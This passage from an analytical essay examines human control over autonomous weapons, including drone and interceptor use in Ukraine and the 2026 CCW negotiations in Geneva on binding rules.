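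Defenders of human control reply that the laws of war apply to people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A court can try a commander, but not a weapon, for ignoring these duties.

This reply is a strong argument for having a responsible person, but it does not show that the person should be at the console. The captain who switches on the automatic mode can check the surroundings and weigh the risks without hurry. Holding the captain responsible is also fairer than blaming a sailor who had six seconds. The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet this way, because somebody has to notice the mistake in time to act. Armies fire shells and missiles that they cannot call back, so the law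 evidently does not require that an attack can be stopped right up to impact. However, the decision to fire matters more when the weapon cannot be recalled.

The critics and the defenders are partly addressing different questions. The critics are mostly right that an operator can contribute little in the last seconds, and the defenders are right that someone has to answer for the decision. The worst arrangement holds a person responsible without giving them the time or information to change the outcome.

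### Drones and interceptors in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made these questions urgent, although much of the evidence comes from companies selling products and governments at war. Soldiers fly small attack drones by watching video from the aircraft. Jamming often cuts the radio link, as do terrain, trees or buildings when the drone descends behind them. Both sides therefore use drones that can finish the attack on their own. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software keeps it in the camera's view and steers the drone towards it.

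In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the analyst Kateryna Bondar gave success rates of 10–20% for drones flown by hand and 70–80% for those with automatic guidance. These are broad estimates, not controlled test results, but the incentive to automate is clear. A person chooses the target but cannot intervene once the link to the drone is lost. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and in that time a soldier may surrender or a civilian car may drive up. A shell cannot be recalled in its last 20 seconds either, but the drone's software may also switch to a similar-looking object, which a shell cannot do.

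Some drones may choose targets themselves. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine has an interest in describing Russian weapons as dangerous, and even if the claim is true, it does not show how often Russian units use this capability.

An earlier dispute shows how hard these claims are to check. UN experts wrote in 2021 that forces affiliated with Libya's government had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission. According to Bode, the company had previously advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement and the denial could both be accurate if they describe different modes, but neither shows which mode the soldiers in Libya selected.

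One operator can also direct a group of drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones and sometimes with up to eight. People chose the target area and ordered the attack, and the drones then set the timing of each strike among themselves. This is cooperative automation in combat, with group sizes similar to those in the simulator studies. The reports do not establish whether an operator would notice in time if the drones jointly selected a wrong target.

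Defenders face too many targets for one person to take time over each. Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian attack drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. Ukraine increasingly uses small, fast interceptor drones against them, and President Zelensky set a goal that summer of producing at least 1,000 interceptors a day. Typically, a radar team finds the target and a pilot steers the interceptor towards it by video. Some manufacturers claim that their interceptors can fly the last stretch automatically.

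If each interception took a pilot 10 minutes, stopping 810 drones would take 135 hours of piloting. A six-hour attack would therefore require 23 pilots working without a break, even if every interceptor hit its target and every pilot was in the right place. If automation cut the pilot's part to two minutes, the number would fall to five.

| Practice | What the person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
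| Drone finishes its attack without a link | Chooses the target, then cannot stop the drone | Reported use; success rates are estimates |
| V2U drone | Possibly nothing after launch | Claimed by Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Group of three to eight drones | Chooses the area and orders the attack | Reported by journalists |
| Interceptor drones | Steers towards the target | Official count of attacking drones; automatic homing claimed by manufacturers |

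Interceptors are the easiest of these to justify. They target aircraft with nobody on board, and Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights, which removes the worst risk, that of shooting down a passenger plane. A country that used the same interceptors near a busy airport would need a much more reliable way to identify targets.

### What Geneva decided

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

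The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as "already a reality". Phalanx in automatic mode fits the definition, but diplomats have concentrated on newer technology.

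A group of government experts, the CCW GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), included "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and a call for states not to make or acquire weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) welcomed specific measures in a later draft that would have given practical guidance on human judgement and control. The ICRC also supported a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

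The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript of the meeting that followed, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes a summary by the experts' chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The agreed elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, require control and human judgement so that its use complies with the law, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

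Several delegations thought the report had lost important parts. Austria complained that a few countries had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Italy's delegate explained that people could exercise both "directly or indirectly". That wording could cover a captain who switches on an automatic gun and never sees its target, so states with very different ideas of control could accept it.

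The next dispute was over whether to turn these elements into a treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the discussion, suggested a slower timetable with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

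A clear majority at the November conference supported Schialer's timetable, but the text became weaker as the week went on. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, it went through these versions:

1. Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and then simply a protocol.
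3. Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first on the presumption that it would become a protocol.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning: negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By 3:30: "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, but the member states will decide that only after the drafting is finished.

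The main states had set out their positions in September and November:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms, with more expert work on how existing law applies |
| China | Develop rules within the convention, under a mandate everyone accepts |
| India | Continue discussions without stigmatising new technology |
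| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support |
| France | Open to negotiations, but willing to accept a mandate that can win consensus |
| Austria and the six other sponsors | A legally binding protocol |

Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but opposed any international rule on how people should exercise it. Russia could therefore say a weapon is under human control by a definition that Austria would reject.

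The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately, and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Both reactions are reasonable. For the first time, the experts must produce an instrument instead of a list of possible elements. But they have no agreed aim beyond that, and no text that specifies what a person must know or be able to stop.

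The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than one would think from that night's argument over it. Even with a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the finished treaty, because adopting it would also have required consensus.

Supporters of binding rules could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they will now have to. South Africa and India had warned in September against dividing the work between forums. A separate treaty could set a stricter standard of human control sooner, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States and Russia, which make 12 of the 28 systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue, would probably stay out.
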